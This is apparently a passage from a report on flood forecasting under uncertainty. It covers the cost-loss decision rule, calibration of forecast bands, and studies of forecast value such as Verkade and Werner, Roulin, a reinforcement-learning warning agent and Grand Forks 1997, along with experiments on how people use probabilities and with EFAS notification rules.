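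Forecasters can give much earlier notice in the same region when the rain comes from a larger weather pattern. The Weather Service's national center highlighted the threat up to five days before several days of heavy rain hit the Hill Country in July 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *Multi-Day Flash Flooding Event Strikes Texas Hill Country* (2026). Before the 2025 flood, the center raised its rating from "Marginal" to "Slight" on 2 July, according to another University of Maryland post.

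Machine learning can estimate the low probabilities directly. Pillosu and colleagues trained a model on US flash flood reports, using rain forecasts statistically adjusted to represent local extremes. Its probabilities were reliable only below 10% one day ahead and below 2% five days ahead. The farmer could therefore use the forecast a day ahead, but a factory that shuts down only when the chance of flooding reaches 30% couldn't rely on a forecast of 30%.

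Forecasters can also allow for a misplaced storm without running more weather forecasts. In a chapter of the summer institute's report, a team of graduate students notes that the HRRR can put rain about 100 kilometres from where it falls. A square catchment of 300 square kilometres is about 17 kilometres across, so such an error can place the whole storm outside it. Running the river model for every member of a weather ensemble can take too long in a flash flood. The students instead run it once and build an ensemble for each catchment from the simulated flows of its neighbours, giving the most weight to nearby catchments of similar size.

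They tested this on the flood of 27 May 2018 in Ellicott City, Maryland, which the river forecast based on the HRRR had missed. The borrowed ensemble included the flood and raised the CRPS skill score by about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no gain over the single forecast and 1 is perfect. When they gave more weight to neighbors in the direction of the misplaced storm, the gain was 0.53 to 0.60. A forecaster would usually learn that direction only after the rain had fallen, so 0.30 is the better estimate for live use. They also chose a flood for which the forecast was known to have misplaced the storm. Testing the method on ordinary nights would show how many false alarms come from applying neighbors' storms to every catchment.

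## When a probability changes the decision

A river is forecast to crest at 4.6 metres tomorrow night in a town that floods at 5.0 metres. Evacuating the streets near the river would cost $1 million and, if the flood came, would prevent $20 million in losses. The decision depends on how likely the river is to rise at least 40 centimetres above the forecast crest.

### The cost-loss rule

The town pays the cost of evacuating, C, whether or not the river floods. If it does flood, evacuating prevents a loss L, but some further damage U, such as wet walls and floors, happens anyway. With a flood probability P, the average costs are:

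evacuate: C + P · U

stay: P · (L + U)

The damage that happens anyway appears on both lines and cancels out. Evacuating is therefore cheaper on average when

P > C / L

This fraction is the cost-loss ratio. For the town it is 1/20, so the official should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 5%. The ratio includes only preventable losses. If total damage were $60 million, dividing by that amount would wrongly lower the threshold to 1.7%.

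If past forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a flood is

P = 1 − Φ((5.0 − forecast crest) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the correct σ is 0.5 metres.

| Forecast crest | Stated σ | Stated chance of a flood | Choice at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 m | None given | None given | Stay |
| 4.6 m | 0.5 m, correct | 21% | Evacuate |
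| 4.6 m | 0.125 m, four times too narrow | 0.07% | Stay |
| 3.0 m | 0.5 m, correct | 0.003% | Stay |
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m, four times too wide | 16% | Evacuate |

At a forecast of 4.6 metres, staying would cost the town $4.2 million on average, so a $1 million evacuation is worth the money. With the narrow band, the average loss appears to be only $14,000. An official who trusts that band will not order an evacuation, and the town will be $3.2 million worse off on average. A band this narrow is realistic, since errors in Gallant and Wilson's test of ten networks were about four times the spread at the highest predicted flows.

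Making every band as wide as possible would cause needless evacuations. At a forecast of 3.0 metres there is almost no danger, but the wide band would lead the town to evacuate, wasting $1 million. Moderate crests are also much more common than high ones. If the town gets ten forecasts of 3.0 metres for each forecast of 4.6 metres, the wide band wastes $10 million for every $3.2 million the narrow band loses.

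What matters is therefore calibration. A wider band improves decisions only where the current one is too narrow for the errors that occur.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the band around a forecast of 4.6 metres were half its proper width, the stated chance would be 5.5% and the town would still evacuate. At a forecast of 4.2 metres, a band only 20% too narrow would lower the stated chance from 5.5% to 2.3%, and the town would not evacuate. But 5.5% is so close to the threshold for evacuating that the two choices cost nearly the same, and the mistake would cost only about $100,000 on average.

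### A lower trigger instead of a probability

An official can apply the rule without seeing a probability. If σ is always 0.5 metres, the chance of a flood exceeds 5% when the forecast crest exceeds 4.18 metres, so a town that evacuates above 4.18 metres will make the same decisions as one that uses the probabilities. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, acknowledge that setting a single-value trigger below the flood level in this way "may bring identical benefits".

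But a trigger of 4.18 metres suits only people with a 5% threshold. The farmer who should move the herd at 2% needs a trigger of 3.97 metres, and the factory that should shut down at 30% needs one of 4.74 metres. An agency could solve this by publishing the typical error once and letting people work out their own triggers.

That solution fails if the error changes from day to day. Suppose the forecast is 4.1 metres on two days. During a steady snowmelt, σ might be 0.3 metres and the chance of a flood 0.1%. Before a thunderstorm, σ might be 0.8 metres and the chance 13%. Under the fixed trigger, everyone stays at home on both days, but the town should evacuate before the thunderstorm. A band that always has the same width gives no more information than a published table of past errors, so an agency that pays for daily probabilities should check that they correctly distinguish such days.

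### When the probability makes no difference

Sometimes every plausible outcome leads to the same choice. With a forecast of 3.0 metres and the correct error, even the 99.9th percentile is about 4.5 metres, so nobody needs to evacuate. With a forecast of 7.0 metres, almost all of the distribution lies above the flood level, so the official should order an evacuation without waiting for an exact percentage.

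This shortcut is safe only if someone has tested the range. The narrow band around 4.6 metres runs from about 4.4 to 4.8, entirely below the flood level, and would wrongly reassure the official. The range must also suit the decision. The cost-loss rule means acting when the forecast's quantile at 1 − C/L is above the flood level. For the evacuation, this is the 95th percentile, 5.4 metres, which is above the flood level, so the official should evacuate. For the factory, it is the 70th percentile, 4.9 metres, which is below the flood level, so the factory should stay open.

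A probability also matters little when an action is cheap and easy to reverse. Calling in a night crew might cost $1,000 and save $2 million in a flood, so it is worth doing if the chance of a flood is above 0.05%. The town would call the crew in even if it relied on the badly narrow band, which gives a chance of 0.07%. If the river stays low, the crew goes home. Releasing water from a reservoir may cost little at the time, but the operator can't get the water back, so the cost should include what that water would have been worth in a dry summer.

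People with very cheap protection may gain little from forecasts, because they can protect themselves whenever the river is high. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) tested AI weather models and found that they struggled to provide value at cost-loss ratios below 1% for several variables, including precipitation.

### Acting in stages and waiting

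Officials can often prepare before they commit to an evacuation. Suppose booking buses and opening shelters today costs $50,000 and makes an evacuation tomorrow $300,000 cheaper. Preparing saves money on average if the chance of evacuating tomorrow is above 50/300, or about 17%.

A town can be much more likely to evacuate than to flood. Suppose the chance of a flood is 4% today, which is too low to evacuate, and tomorrow's forecast will either raise it to 20%, which is high enough, or lower it to zero. The chance of the higher forecast must be one in five, because tomorrow's possible forecasts have to average 4%. The town therefore has a one-in-five chance of evacuating tomorrow and should prepare today.

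Roulin (2007), in *Skill and relative economic value of medium-range hydrological ensemble predictions*, studied a similar choice with forecasts for the Demer river in Belgium, issued six and three days before possible high water. The costs were invented. Acting in two steps cost less in total than doing everything late, and the benefit was greatest when the first step was cheap. When the early step cost only 1% of the preventable loss, it was worth taking at a much lower probability than the later step. When it made up a fifth of the total cost, the best early threshold was usually higher than the later one.

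Roulin also tested a rule of acting only if two successive forecasts passed a threshold, and found that it added no value. This weakens the case for waiting until a signal persists, which Cloke and colleagues had reported as a way to reduce false alarms.

Waiting can still pay if the next forecast will be much better. Suppose the next one will show for certain whether the river floods, but a late evacuation prevents D million dollars less damage. The town that waits pays for an evacuation, and suffers the extra damage, only if the flood comes. At today's chance of 21.2%, waiting is cheaper than evacuating now if

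0.212 × (1 + D) < 1

so the delay must cost less than about $3.7 million in a flood. If today's chance were 60%, the limit would be only $0.7 million. Real forecasts are never certain, which lowers both limits. And if the next forecast couldn't change the decision, the town would gain nothing by waiting for it.

The earliest warnings aren't always the best either. In Verkade and Werner's study of a small river in Glasgow, residents could save no more of their belongings with six hours' notice than with five, but the six-hour forecasts had more misses and false alarms. For people with cost-loss ratios up to about 0.8, single-value warnings worked best when issued five hours ahead. People with higher ratios did better with one hour's notice, because the one-hour forecasts raised no false alarms.

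### What the rule leaves out

The $20 million covers only property. If the flood would also kill four people, and officials value preventing each death at $10 million, the preventable loss becomes $60 million and the threshold falls to 1.7%. Many officials would refuse to name such a figure, but their decisions still imply one. An official who follows the rule and doesn't evacuate at a 3% chance is valuing everything the evacuation could save, including lives, at less than $33 million. Evacuations can also harm people, particularly frail patients, and that harm should be counted in the cost of evacuating. Verkade and Werner left deaths out of their estimates.

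At exactly 5%, following the rule means 19 unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one. If people stop leaving, later warnings will prevent less harm. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the cost-loss model so that the share of people who comply depends on the false alarm rate, which in turn depends on the warning threshold. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that one false alarm that people understand usually doesn't weaken their response to the next warning, but repeated ones can have a different effect.

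The rule also adds up money regardless of who loses it. Shopkeepers might bear most of the $1 million cost, while most of the $20 million falls on families without insurance. And it treats a certain loss of $1 million as equal to a 5% chance of losing $20 million. If the larger loss would bankrupt a town, the town has good reason to act at probabilities below 5%. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the standard measure of forecast value for assuming yes-or-no decisions and users who are neutral about risk.

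Officials rarely know their costs and losses exactly, and Verkade and Werner point out that the ratio between them may change with the height of the flood and the lead time. The decision doesn't always depend on the exact ratio, though. If the preventable loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million, the threshold lies between 2.5% and 10%, and a 21% chance is above that whole range.

### What forecasts have been worth

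Researchers usually measure the benefit of a forecast by its relative economic value:

V = (average expense without a forecast − average expense with it) / (average expense without a forecast − average expense with a perfect one)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means that the forecast is no better than having none, and a negative score means that acting on it makes people worse off. For a user with cost-loss ratio r, Verkade and Werner calculate it from the numbers of hits h, misses m and false alarms f:

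V = [h − (h + f) · r] / [(h + m) · (1 − r)]

They applied it to the White Cart Water, which floods parts of southern Glasgow and responds to rain in about three hours. They used five years of past errors to add probabilities to a conventional model's single-value forecasts, then tested the result on almost 11 later years. Of the 15,872 three-hour-ahead forecasts, 15 were for times when the river was above its flood level. The last three columns apply the formula to their counts.

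| Warning rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Value at r = 5% | Value at r = 30% | Value at r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value above the flood level | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Chance of at least 50% | 11 | 4 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Chance of at least 10% | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.51 | −0.13 |

Warning at a 10% chance captures almost all the value of a perfect forecast for a town with a 5% threshold, but is worse than no warnings for someone with a 50% threshold. Because warning at lower probabilities wouldn't suit everyone, Verkade and Werner questioned a suggestion in the official review of England's 2007 floods that agencies consider doing so.

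An agency could raise the score from 0.39 to 0.72 without publishing a probability, by issuing the median of the corrected forecast as a single value, which amounts to warning at a 50% chance. That is more than half of the improvement from 0.39 to 0.94. The rest came from warning at a lower probability.

Even perfect warnings three hours ahead would reduce expected annual damage by only about £10,600 out of £395,000, before the cost of responding, because residents would have little time to save anything. At a 5% ratio, the gain from 0.39 to 0.94 is worth about £5,500 a year. Two more hours of warning were worth more on this river than using probabilities. By the same calculation, the single-value forecast five hours ahead was worth about £24,000 a year, compared with £9,400 for the best probabilistic rule in the table. But Verkade and Werner used the rain that actually fell, so live forecasts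 five hours ahead would be less reliable. They also call their single-value system a stereotype, since real forecasters add their own judgment before warning anyone.

Roulin's results are more favorable to ensembles, probably in part because the forecasts were made days ahead and included the uncertainty in the rain. Roulin ran ECMWF's 50-member ensemble weather forecasts from late 2000 to early 2006 through a river model for the Demer and the Ourthe. On the Ourthe, the ensemble still had skill nine days ahead, while forecasts based on one weather run had none by day seven. People with low cost-loss ratios gained most. For them, the ensemble nine days ahead was worth more than a single-value forecast six days ahead.

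Those results are weak evidence about rare floods, because Roulin counted any flow above the 95th percentile, which a river exceeds on about 18 days a year. The study also included days when the river was already high, which inflated the value. Most comparisons used flows simulated from measured rain instead of flows recorded at the gauge. When Roulin used the gauge records on the Ourthe, the value three days ahead was much lower.

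Ensembles showed a similar advantage in recent tests of AI weather forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the range of cost-loss ratios for which forecasts one day ahead had positive value.

| Event | Single-value forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually warm weather | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Unusually cold weather | 0.05 to 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.89 |

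The town's ratio of 0.05 is at the edge of the range where the single-value forecast is useful, but well within the ensemble's range. From day seven, the ensemble's value shifted toward users with low ratios, while the single-value forecast kept a little value for warm weather at ratios above about 0.3. Temperature is easier to forecast than flood-producing rain, so the ranges of useful ratios could be much narrower for floods.

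Many published values are higher than a real user would achieve, because researchers choose the best warning threshold after seeing the outcomes. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents six-hour ensemble forecasts of extreme rain, tries every available threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. Under this method, a forecast that always gives half the true probability scores as well as an accurate one, because the best threshold for the town moves from 5% to 2.5%. An official who doesn't know about the error would keep using 5% and act too rarely. *Probabilistic Transformers* instead sets the threshold equal to the cost-loss ratio, as that official would. An agency choosing a flood model should ask for values calculated this way, because they fall when the probabilities are wrong.

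### A network trained to issue warnings

Baste and colleagues use a second neural network to choose the threshold. Their Flood Risk Communication Agent takes the same weather and basin data as their forecasting networks and picks one of 32 percentiles, from the 80th to the 99.99th, of the logistic network's distribution. The discharge at that percentile determines the warning level, so a higher percentile produces stronger warnings. The agent operates only when the 85th percentile is above the 2-year flood level.

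It learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. During training it tries different percentiles and gradually favors those that earn higher rewards. Baste and colleagues gave it +100 when the predicted flood was in the same size class as the real one, −5,000 when it was in a lower class, and 0 when it was in a higher one. With two warning levels, the rewards are:

| Warning | If the smaller flood comes | If the larger flood comes |
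|---|---|---|
| Lower | +100 | −5,000 |
| Higher | 0 | +100 |

If the larger flood has probability p, the average reward is 100(1 − p) − 5,000p for the lower warning and 100p for the higher one. The higher warning is better when

p > 100 / 5,200 ≈ 2%

The rewards therefore imply a cost-loss ratio of about 2%, and an agent that followed them exactly would choose roughly the 98th percentile. The agent mostly chose the 95th, so it gave the higher warning at a stated chance of about 5%. The true chance may have been higher, because the logistic network puts too little probability in its upper tail. One likely reason the agent chose the lower percentile is that about 67% of the training batches produced no reward, so it had little to learn from.

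Baste and colleagues compared the agent with two fixed rules, using the single-value LSTM or always using the 99th percentile.

| Flood size | Warning rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year to 10-year | Agent | 605 | 566 | 132 |
| 2-year to 10-year | Single value | 337 | 941 | 25 |
| 2-year to 10-year | 99th percentile | 704 | 338 | 261 |
| 10-year to 100-year | Agent | 22 | 83 | 34 |
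| 10-year to 100-year | Single value | 21 | 107 | 11 |
| 10-year to 100-year | 99th percentile | 35 | 54 | 50 |

Each row adds up to the number of real floods in its size range, 1,303 or 139, so the false alarms seem to be real floods for which the warning was too high. The table therefore appears to leave out warnings on days without any flood, which are the false alarms a town would probably mind most.

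According to the paper's abstract, the agent outperformed the fixed rules, but this depends on how much a miss matters. Scored by the agent's own rewards, the 99th percentile did far better on these floods, with 257 fewer misses and 112 more hits, worth about 1.3 million points. The agent could make up the difference only if the 99th percentile raised about 13,000 more false alarms on days without a flood. The table also omits a fixed 95th percentile, which would be the most informative comparison because it would show whether the agent learned anything beyond that one number.

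The reviewers Poudel and Steinschneider weren't convinced that the agent improved on a fixed percentile, and asked for a justification of its rewards. In *Reply to RC2*, Baste and colleagues agree that the agent is exploratory and should serve as a proof of concept. If the probabilities are calibrated and the stakes are known, the cost-loss rule already gives the right percentile. A trained agent could still help if it learned when the probabilities are too low, for example on small, steep rivers after a dry month.

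Baste and colleagues chose the rewards largely by rule of thumb and found that small changes could make the agent avoid misses with almost no regard for false alarms, or the reverse. They consider the rewards a subjective choice for the decision-maker, but in their experiment the developers set them and used the same numbers for every catchment. With a reward of 100 for a hit, a town with a 5% threshold would need a penalty of 1,800 for a miss instead of 5,000.

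Tran and colleagues argue that forecasters should build people's objectives and tolerance for uncertainty into the forecasting process. Few mayors could say whether −5,000 is the right penalty, but they could more easily say whether they would accept 51 unnecessary higher warnings for each necessary one, which is what a threshold of 1 in 52 means. The officials responsible for an evacuation should set that threshold with the people it affects, and developers can then convert it into rewards.

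## Do people act better when they are told the uncertainty?

On 27 February 1997, the US National Weather Service published two possible crests for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet if normal amounts did. The record was 48.8 feet, set in a 1979 flood that the city survived. According to an eyewitness account in Athenium's *Extreme weather moments red river flood* (2020), the city's levee was meant for crests of up to 52 feet, so it seemed to have three feet to spare above the higher forecast.

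The river crested at 54.35 feet that April and 90% of Grand Forks evacuated, according to the City of Grand Forks' *1997 Flood*. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review puts the damage in and around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks at $3.6 billion and reports no deaths directly due to the flooding.

The National Weather Service had repeated the figure of 49 feet for more than six weeks. It kept that figure even after a blizzard in early April brought more precipitation than the outlook assumed. Its timetable shows a first proper crest forecast of 50 feet on 14 April. The forecast then rose in small steps to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April, when levees were already failing at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. Crews had kept adding "just one more foot" to the emergency levees until it was too late to save critical buildings and higher neighborhoods instead.

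### How people read 49 feet

According to *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's review, the review team interviewed people who had used the forecasts and found that they interpreted them differently. Some thought the crest forecast was a maximum, some took it as certain, and others thought it could be off by 2% to 10%. Many thought the two outlook figures were the lowest and highest possible crests, although the higher one was roughly a median. People also became complacent because 49 feet was so close to the 1979 record.

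The agency already had the evidence to correct this. The river had reached or passed the higher figure in five of the 11 earlier years with outlooks, so forecasters could have said it had a nearly even chance of passing 49 feet. The chance of passing 52 feet depends on how large the errors usually were. The table assumes these errors follow a bell curve centered on 49 feet.

| Standard deviation of past errors | Chance of a crest above 52 feet |
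|---|---|
| 2 feet | 7% |
| 3 feet | 16% |
| 5 feet | 27% |

Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, found that the agency's forecasts for the next four days could be wrong by several feet and tended to be too low. An error of 3 feet is therefore plausible for an outlook issued seven weeks before the crest. Even a 7% chance of $3.6 billion in damage is an average loss of about $250 million, although preparation could have prevented only part of it.

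A range based on past errors might still have been too narrow. The forecast rose in April mainly because the rating curve, which converts flow into water level, was wrong near the record. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* explains that ice, debris and the volume of runoff change the relationship between flow and level from flood to flood, so forecasters can define it precisely only by measuring the flow during the flood.

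The review concluded that many users thought the forecasts were more precise than they were, even though the forecasts came with qualifications. It recommended that the regional forecast center look into estimating exceedance probabilities from its past outlooks. Ten years later, officials told MPR News (*Lessons from the flood*, 2007) that forecasters now stressed uncertainty more strongly. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) used the case to examine the trade-off between people's desire for certainty in a forecast and the risk of missing a flood.

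Nobody can know whether Grand Forks would have acted on a 16% chance. Some users told the review team that they wanted a single best estimate, while others wanted a full probability distribution or a range as long as it was narrow. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value.

### Salting roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) used a game about icy roads to compare people who saw a probability with people who didn't. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the design and results in detail.

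The players were 304 psychology students at the University of Washington. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt a town's roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. They could win a few real dollars by playing well. Salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Some students saw only the temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing or a recommendation based on the 17% threshold.

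| Forecast | Average cost above the best possible, per night | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and chance as "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well. Probabilities also helped when LeClerc doubled the typical forecast error. On nights when salting was the right choice both before and after the change, students who saw a probability salted 72% of the time with the worse forecasts, up from 64%, while those who didn't see one salted 58% of the time, down from 63%.

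These results come from students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Among those who began with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference. If the same is true of floods, an agency that adds probabilities after a series of bad forecasts may see little benefit.

The recommendation was correct given the probabilities, but it didn't improve decisions significantly. Students gave up on it after an average of only three nights. There was no frost on almost 60% of the nights when it advised salting, so they probably felt they were wasting money.

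### False alarms and trust

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms, or a probability alongside the advice, would reduce the cry wolf effect. LeClerc's dissertation reports a version with 388 students and a $5,000 penalty, which made a 20% chance of frost the correct threshold for salting. The computer recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, depending on the group. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

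Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or how closely students followed the advice. Adding the probability to the 20% advice lowered the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. The lowest possible was $920, so this removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Students also followed the advice more closely, although the increase in their trust was not statistically significant.

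This is good evidence for explaining warnings instead of issuing fewer. But changing the threshold lowered the false alarm rate only from 64% to 60%, which people would hardly notice. A town that evacuates at a 5% chance of flooding could have a much higher false alarm rate, and the experiment can't show whether stating the probability would keep people's trust there.

In real flood warnings, people's impression of the false alarm rate may matter more than the rate itself. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, studied evacuation in Kyushu, Japan, and found no significant relationship between the actual and perceived rates. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but the effect was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms. They suggest encouraging people to treat an unnecessary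 evacuation as a drill.

### A game about a floodgate

In *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013) tested a flood decision on 98 people at a conference session on ensemble forecasting. The players controlled a gate that could divert a river onto farmland to protect a town. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers, and leaving it closed cost 7,000 if the river passed 3.9 metres. They played six rounds with error bands and flood probabilities, then replayed the same six forecasts in a different order, four with only the predicted level and two with an error band as well.

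Two of the forecasts show how a single value can make the safer case look more dangerous.

| Forecast | Chance of flooding | Opened the gate with full information | Opened the gate with the level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m, give or take 0.07 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.52 m, give or take 0.51 m | 24% | About 44% | 10% |

Of the 98 players, 72 finished with less money in the second game, 12 with the same amount and 14 with more. The average loss was 3,000 tokens. Some of this could be luck, because only two of the six forecasts ended in a flood. Expected costs calculated from the stated probabilities don't depend on that luck. By the cost-loss rule, players should open the gate when the chance of flooding is above 2,000/7,000, or 29%. The majority's choices in the first game all followed this rule and had an expected cost of about 8,600 tokens, compared with 11,100 for the majority's choices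 in the second game.

The order of the games is a bigger problem, because everyone played with full information first and the second game opened with a flood, which may have made players too cautious afterwards. The players had also chosen to attend a session on ensembles, so they were probably better than most people at using them. The Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) reports better decisions and lower costs with probabilities in a similar game, but its 80 players were also hydrologists.

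### When people misread the chance, or never hear the warning

Seeing probabilities made some decisions worse. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, LeClerc's students should have salted the roads, but those who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only the temperature. A chance of about one in five may have sounded too small to justify the cost. This is a serious problem for flood warnings, because evacuating often makes sense even when the chance of a flood is much lower than that.

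Replacing numbers with words is unlikely to help. *Flash flood knowledge and uncertainty communication in warnings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,235 people in Australia, of whom 380 had worked or volunteered in emergency management. Respondents read heavy-rain warnings and estimated the chance of a flash flood. The average estimate was 55% when the warning used "likely" and 51% when it used "possible". Individual estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. The paper recommends giving a defined numerical probability alongside the word.

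In a laboratory experiment that didn't involve floods, *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people made less rational decisions about highly likely outcomes when they were told the likelihood in words.

Uncertainty may also lead people to wait. In the Australian survey, 17% said they would wait for more information after a warning of heavy rain that might cause flash flooding, but a flash flood may arrive before that information does. Emergency workers' answers didn't differ significantly from the public's. The survey didn't compare warnings with and without a stated chance, so it can't show whether uncertainty made people more likely to wait.

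Many people fail to act for reasons unrelated to probabilities. Murdock, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the past to inform flood risk management*, surveyed 550 residents of Wallonia, Belgium, who were affected by the July 2021 floods. A third said they had received no warning, and 56% didn't know how to respond effectively. People whose homes suffered most were less likely to have received an official warning. Authorities made no river forecasts for some of the worst-hit tributaries, including the Vesdre. Verviers, a town on the Vesdre, first received a message that dam releases wouldn't affect it. A message urging extreme caution came only later that evening.

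Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of six of this century's worst weather disasters, in which forecasts were adequate but the delivery of warnings and the response failed. In 2013, forecasters correctly predicted Typhoon Haiyan's landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but many residents didn't understand the term "storm surge", so a probability of one wouldn't have helped them.

### One forecast for three audiences

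The earlier forecast of a 4.6-metre crest tomorrow night gave the town a 21% chance of flooding. Flood Hub's display would show everyone the same median, but the people who have to act need different information.

| Audience | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Operator of a dam upstream | Hourly inflow for the next five days from every ensemble member, with the river model's own errors added, and the chance that total inflow exceeds the free space in the reservoir. |
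| Emergency manager | Most likely crest: 4.6 metres, at about 2 a.m. Chance of passing 5.0 metres, when riverside streets flood: 21%. Chance of passing 5.2 metres, when the main bridge closes: 12%. Reasonable worst case: 5.4 metres, with about a 1 in 20 chance of a higher crest. At 5.4 metres, water enters the care home. |
| Residents near the river | Leave the streets between the river and Mill Road by 6 p.m. tomorrow. Water may enter homes there overnight and block the road out. The chance is about 1 in 5, so your street will probably stay dry, but if you wait for the water you may not be able to leave. Never walk or drive through floodwater. |

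The dam operator needs each ensemble member's full sequence of inflows because the decision depends on the total volume of water as well as the peak. Suppose one member forecasts 30 million cubic metres on the first day and 10 million on the second, and another forecasts the reverse. Both total 40 million, but the daily highs on a chart would add up to 60 million. An operator who relied on the chart might release water unnecessarily.

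The emergency manager needs to know a few water levels at which something changes in the town. LeClerc quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers, which helped raise the emergency levees at Grand Forks. In 2013 the general told atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Green, Kabir and colleagues also warn in *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts* (2017) that more information doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

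A reasonable worst case is a high water level that the river has only a small chance of exceeding. Agencies should always state that chance, because people may otherwise take the figure as a maximum, as some did at Grand Forks. Emergency managers can use the worst case to plan for the care home, even if they expect the building to stay dry. Agencies should probably leave the worst case out of the short public warning, since some people will treat the highest number as the forecast.

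Residents need the instruction first. Stating the chance as well tells them that a false alarm is likely, and the road-salting results suggest it may help people keep following the advice. The example also explains why leaving makes sense at a 1 in 5 chance, because the number alone may sound reassuring. Describing the likely impact seems sensible too, but *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings* notes that there is little scientific evidence that it improves the public's decisions.

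### How to say that a model is outside its experience

Two models could give the same 21% chance with the same uncertainty band, even if one had forecast hundreds of similar storms and the other had no data on rain like tomorrow's. Users wouldn't learn of this difference from a wider band on the second forecast, because they would still assume that someone had tested the band.

The problem may not be visible in the forecast. The Swiss network never predicted more than 60 mm of discharge per day, even with 1,000 mm of rain a day, so its forecast for an unprecedented storm could look like an ordinary flood. An agency should therefore compare the model's rain and soil inputs with its training data, and check whether the river is likely to rise above the highest flow crews have measured there. It should also check for missing gauge readings.

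If one of these checks fails, the agency could add a separate notice for the emergency manager:

"The rain forecast for tomorrow is heavier than any storm this model was trained on. In tests on such storms, the crests it predicted were usually too low. The 21% is therefore unreliable, and the crest could be higher than 5.4 metres. The duty forecaster recommends evacuating, based on the rain forecast and the upstream gauges."

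The sentence about crests being too low should be included only if tests support it. The notice for residents could be shorter: "This storm may be worse than any on record here, and we can't give a reliable chance of flooding. Leave by 6 p.m. tomorrow."

People will pay less attention to the notice if it appears too often. Suppose a system checks 20 unrelated inputs and issues the notice whenever any of them passes a level expected on one day in 1,000. The notice would appear on about 2% of days, or seven times a year. An agency can avoid this by checking only the inputs that matter most for floods and by counting how often unusually large errors followed past notices.

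Flood maps need the same kind of notice. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) presents a machine-learning ensemble whose 20 members produce maps of the chance of flooding. Most places on the maps have a chance near zero or 100%, with only a narrow band in between. The paper warns that the ensemble is overconfident and that readers shouldn't treat its percentages as calibrated. A resident whose house is just outside the band would see a chance near zero and have no way of knowing that the figure isn't calibrated.

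### The missing field trials

The experiments with the clearest results used students who could win a few dollars, or flood specialists at a conference. None of the participants faced the difficulties of a real evacuation, such as leaving home at night or finding transport for an elderly parent. The surveys included more ordinary residents, but relied on hypothetical warnings or memories of a flood. Tran and colleagues report that a review drawing on more than 350 workshop participants still listed how to communicate uncertainty and how to measure people's responses among the main research gaps.

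None of these studies randomly assigned real flood warnings with and without probabilities, and none tested warnings produced by machine learning. It is therefore unknown whether residents would trust a 21% probability from a neural network as much as one from a local forecaster, or whether a notice that conditions are outside the model's training data would make them leave sooner or ignore the forecast.

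A field trial could use the same machine-learning forecast and instruction everywhere, but state the chance of flooding in the warnings for only half the towns. If people responded independently, detecting a rise in evacuation from 40% to 50% would take about 400 people in each group. But neighbors hear the same sirens and copy one another, so the trial would need dozens of towns, and probably several flood seasons.

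## What existing rules and protocols require

Several public bodies already have written rules that tie an action to the probability of a flood. Some of these rules require a much higher probability than the 5% at which the town would evacuate under the cost-loss rule.

### When EFAS notifies a country

EFAS, the European flood system, emails a formal notification to the national authority concerned when a forecast meets three conditions. EFAS lists them in the user guide for version 5.6, which was due for release in February 2026:

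- The total probability of passing the river's 5-year flood level is at least 50%.
- The flood starts more than 48 hours and less than seven days after the time of the forecast.
- The catchment is larger than 1,000 square kilometres.

The email gives the river basin, the predicted start and the earliest peak. EFAS sends only one email per event, after which the national authority has to follow the forecasts itself.

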